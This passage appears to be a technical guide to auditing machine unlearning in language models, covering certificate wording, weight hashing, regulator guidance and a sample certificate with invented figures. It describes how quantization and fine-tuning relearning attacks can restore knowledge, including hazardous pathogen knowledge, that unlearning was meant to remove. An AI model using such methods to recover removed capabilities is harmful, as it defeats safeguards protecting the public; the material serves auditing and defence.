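Some methods need more noise when the forget set is larger. In rewind-to-delete, the noise grows at least in proportion to the forget set's share of the data. A provider could instead use differential privacy during the original training, which makes later unlearning unnecessary, but the noise then grows with the number of records it may have to delete. Koloskova and colleagues tried this on the 100-class task at ε = 50, and accuracy never passed 20%. The noise formula for their own method doesn't depend on the size of the forget set, though deleting a lot of data still leaves less to train on.

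All these theorems apply only to records listed for removal. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their work from attempts to remove a topic. A certified model, like a retrained one, may still output a phone number that also appears in the retained data. To remove hazardous biology, the provider would have to list every document that teaches it, and the guarantee would not cover any documents the list missed. An auditor who wants to know whether the model can still help someone grow a pathogen has to test the model, even if the certificate is valid.

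## Writing a certificate that covers the model as well as the run

An auditor may finish with a matching replay, several test results and perhaps a theorem, and must report them in terms that a regulator can rely on. The table shows the wording that each kind of evidence supports when the result favors the provider.

| Evidence | What the auditor can write | What the auditor can't write |
|---|---|---|
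| Replay | The provider ran this procedure on this data from this checkpoint, and it produced these weights. | The model has lost the knowledge. |
| Output and activation checks | The model did no better than chance on these questions, and these classifiers found no trace of the forget set. | The weights no longer contain the knowledge. |
| Relearning test | This attack, with this data and budget, did not recover these facts. | No attack can recover them. |
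| Reference model | After the same attack, the model scored about the same as one that never had the knowledge, within this margin of error. | The provider's model is equivalent to one that never had the knowledge. |
| Theorem, with a replay | This run limited the influence of the listed records to this ε and δ. | The model can't produce the facts in those records. |

The sentences in the middle column don't imply any of those on the right, even when combined. For example, a replay and a failed relearning attack together show only that a known procedure produced a model that withstood one attack.

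The auditor should also report every test, including the ones that went badly. Xue and colleagues cite a model that passed one check for unlearning and failed another, and warn that providers may show only the results that suit them.

### Tying the test to the deployed weights

Once the auditor has tested the final model, the transcript may seem unnecessary, but the auditor still needs it to interpret the test:

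- The starting checkpoint gives the baseline. A score of 27% means little unless the auditor knows that the model scored 80% before unlearning.
- The forget set determines which questions the auditor can use. The held-out relearning test assumes that the provider tried to unlearn both the facts used for training and the facts used for testing.
- The settings let the auditor run the same procedure on another model, such as one for which a reference model already exists.

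The transcript also identifies the final weights, so the auditor can check that the provider deployed the same weights that the auditor tested. If H is a cryptographic hash and the replay is exact, the auditor needs

H(W_replayed) = H(W_tested) = H(W_deployed)

If the replay matches only to within a tolerance, the auditor's replayed weights differ slightly from the provider's and have a different hash. The auditor should then test the provider's logged final weights, because those are the ones in use.

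A hash of a whole file also changes if someone saves the same weights in a different layout. To avoid false alarms, the two parties can agree to hash the weights themselves, in a fixed order and number format.

Tiwary and colleagues' system illustrates that a matching hash doesn't show which weights produce the text users see. For a hosted service, the certificate should therefore list every model, adapter, output filter and external database the service uses. Databases should be included because the service may look up a fact that the weights don't contain.

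### Copies at lower precision

Providers and users often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. A model with seven billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Quantization can undo unlearning without any further training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two ways of protecting the knowledge the model should keep. With that protection, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After 4-bit quantization, the average rose to 83%.

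The table shows how closely the models could continue passages from the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Retain training" means ordinary training on the retain set, and "output matching" means keeping the model's predictions on that set close to the original model's.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
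| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with output matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with output matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantization brought three of the four unlearned models most of the way back to the quantized original's score. The retrained model's score hardly changed, so quantization doesn't create this ability in a model that never had it. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without protection stayed at zero, but it had also lost everything it was supposed to keep.

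The cause is rounding. A simple quantizer with N bits replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step Δ is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves each weight by 1. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, each has a 1/25, or 4%, chance of crossing a boundary at 4 bits and a 64% chance at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 96% of the weights would therefore round to the same values as in the quantized original.

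Unlearning runs tend to make small changes because large ones damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that three popular benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of an eight-billion-weight Llama model. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failure.

Quantization is also a useful test of the full-precision model. Simple rounding uses only the unlearned weights, so it can't add any information about the forgotten facts. In Deeb and Roger's terms,

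I(Q(U(θ)); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

If the 4-bit copy can produce the answers, the full-precision weights must have contained them. The test takes minutes and doesn't risk re-teaching the model the answers. On a set of news articles, two more advanced quantizers, which use general text to adjust their rounding, recovered about as much as simple rounding did.

A pass is much weaker evidence. Large weight changes survive rounding whether or not they remove any knowledge, and a provider can make the changes larger on purpose. Zhang and colleagues did this by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For NPO with retain training, the 4-bit score on the books fell from 66.0 to 0.0. For gradient ascent with retain training, the same method lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

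Some newer methods, including JensUn from Singh and colleagues, withstand quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some of their general ability. The auditor should therefore test each precision that the provider distributes and list each copy's hash in the certificate.

### Copies that someone has trained further

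A fine-tuned copy also has new weights and a new hash, so the certificate doesn't cover it. McKinney and colleagues restored the unlearned knowledge in RMU and ELM models by training them on general Wikipedia text, so a customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless company documents might accidentally bring back unlearned knowledge too.

A provider that hosts the model can repeat the tests after each fine-tuning job and withdraw a version that fails, but it can't do that once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues note that users download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from one site, and OpenAI has no reliable way to recall those copies. For an open-weight model, the certificate should state how much training the auditor tried, so readers can judge how much effort an attacker might need.

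Copies from before the unlearning run are a simpler problem, because they still contain everything the run was meant to remove. If the provider has already published the original weights, the certificate should mention it.

### Keeping the evidence safe

To replay a run, the auditor needs the starting checkpoint and the forget set, which together contain everything the provider was trying to delete. An archive of both may therefore be a greater risk than the unlearned model. The audit also produces sensitive material, including the test questions with their answers and, if a relearning attack succeeds, a model with the knowledge restored. The auditor has to protect or delete these too.

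For personal data, the safest approach is to replay the run soon afterwards and then delete the checkpoint and the forget set. Nobody can repeat the replay after that, so readers have to trust the auditor's signed report. The provider can keep hashes of the deleted files, but a hash of a short record can reveal the record. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern GPU can hash them all within seconds to find the match. Adding a long secret random number to the record before hashing prevents this.

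Storing personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, so a provider that receives a valid erasure request needs a legal ground to keep that person's records for an audit.

Hazardous knowledge is different because the main concern is theft, and a regulator may want to repeat the replay years later. The provider could encrypt the archive and split the key with the auditor so neither can open it alone.

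Someone who can query both the original model and the unlearned one may also be able to work out which data the provider deleted, as Shrishak (2025) warns in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*.

The opposite problem is that the provider may no longer have the data. Shrishak points out that retraining is possible only if the developer still has the training set. The French data protection authority, CNIL, says that a developer who can't identify the people in its training data doesn't have to keep that data just to answer their requests. A provider may therefore have a good reason for lacking the data an auditor needs to replay the run.

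### What data protection authorities say

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This standard is close to the extraction claim. The assessment has to consider direct access to the model as well as ordinary use.

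The EDPB asks authorities to check first that the developer built the model as planned, which is the kind of thing a replay can verify. It then asks them to look at how the developer tested the model. Passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks", according to the opinion. Ideally, the documentation should show who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

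Elsewhere, the opinion lists unlearning among optional safeguards that go beyond legal requirements, including "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". A provider can't take this as a ruling that unlearning satisfies an erasure request. An authority may order a developer that processed data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, in some cases, the whole dataset or the model.

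CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) considers retraining the most effective way to act on requests about a model. If retraining would be disproportionate, it recommends measures such as output filters, provided the developer shows that they are effective and that people can't get round them. CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. It also wants developers to encourage users of earlier versions to delete or replace them.

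The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* in December 2024. In the chapter *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO reports that the arguments it received about unlearning were mainly about theory, not current practice. It says output filters may not be enough because they don't remove data from the model. Organisations must be able to handle requests about the trained model as well as the training data if the model contains personal data.

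Shrishak's report says more directly that approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. The EDPB commissioned the report, but it doesn't necessarily represent the board's position. The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, lists machine unlearning as one of six technology trends in *TechSonar 2025* (2024).

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) argue in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that unlearning might also help providers comply with the EU's AI Act. They write as researchers, not regulators, and say it will help only if researchers close gaps, some of them large, between what unlearning can do now and what compliance requires.

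### A sample certificate

Suppose the provider has tried to remove 785 facts about growing a pathogen. The auditor divides them at random into five groups of 157, using three groups for the relearning attack, one to choose its settings and one for the final test. With invented results, the certificate might read:

> 1. The provider ran 150 steps of the unlearning procedure in Annex 1, from the checkpoint with hash A, on the forget set with hash B. The auditor replayed every step and obtained identical final weights, with hash C.
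> 2. On 5 December 2026, the provider's public service used the weights with hash C, with no other model and no output filter or external database.
> 3. The auditor fine-tuned all the weights on 471 four-choice questions about the forgotten facts. The auditor tried six learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, with up to six passes through the questions, and chose the settings that scored best on 157 other questions.
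> 4. The fine-tuned model answered 42 of 157 new questions correctly (27%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 34%). Guessing gives 25% on average.
> 5. After the same attack, the model from before unlearning answered 126 correctly (80%). A model in which the auditor had deliberately hidden the facts answered 113 (72%), and a reference model that never had them answered 41 (26%).
> 6. Without further training, the 8-bit copy with hash D answered 41 correctly and the 4-bit copy with hash E answered 40.
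> 7. The auditor did not test other kinds of attack, practical laboratory skills or copies with other hashes.
> 8. This certificate expires on 5 December 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the weights or anyone publishes an attack that recovers knowledge after the same unlearning procedure.

The learning rates and number of passes are those Deeb and Roger used, but they reported the best score on the test questions, which biases the result upward. Choosing the settings on separate questions avoids this bias and makes the confidence interval easier to interpret.

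The interval is still wide. A model that knew 19 of the 157 answers and guessed the rest would average 34%, so the result doesn't rule out that about 12% of the facts survived in a form this attack can recover. The score differs from the reference model's by less than one percentage point, but the margin of error on that difference is about ten points either way.

The auditor could narrow the interval by repeating the attack five times, using a different group as the final test each time. That would give 785 test answers and a margin of about three points, but it would take five times as much computation.

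The 72% in item 5 matters as much as the 27% in item 4, because it shows that the attack can find these facts in at least one model that hides them.

A provider might prefer to publish something shorter:

> An independent audit has verified that our model no longer contains any knowledge of how to grow the pathogen. A bit-for-bit replay confirmed the unlearning, and the model now scores at chance level. The removal is permanent and applies to all versions of the model.

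The provider could write this after the same audit, but the evidence doesn't support it. The first sentence treats one failed attack as proof that the knowledge is gone, and doesn't mention that nobody tested practical skills. The replay confirmed only that the run took place. The reader can't tell from "scores at chance level" whether the auditor tried to bring the knowledge back before measuring the scores, and a model whose knowledge is only suppressed can also score near chance. The auditor tested three sets of weights, not all versions. Even if the run had removed every fact, "permanent" would be wrong for a model with public weights, because anyone who has the facts can train the model on them again.
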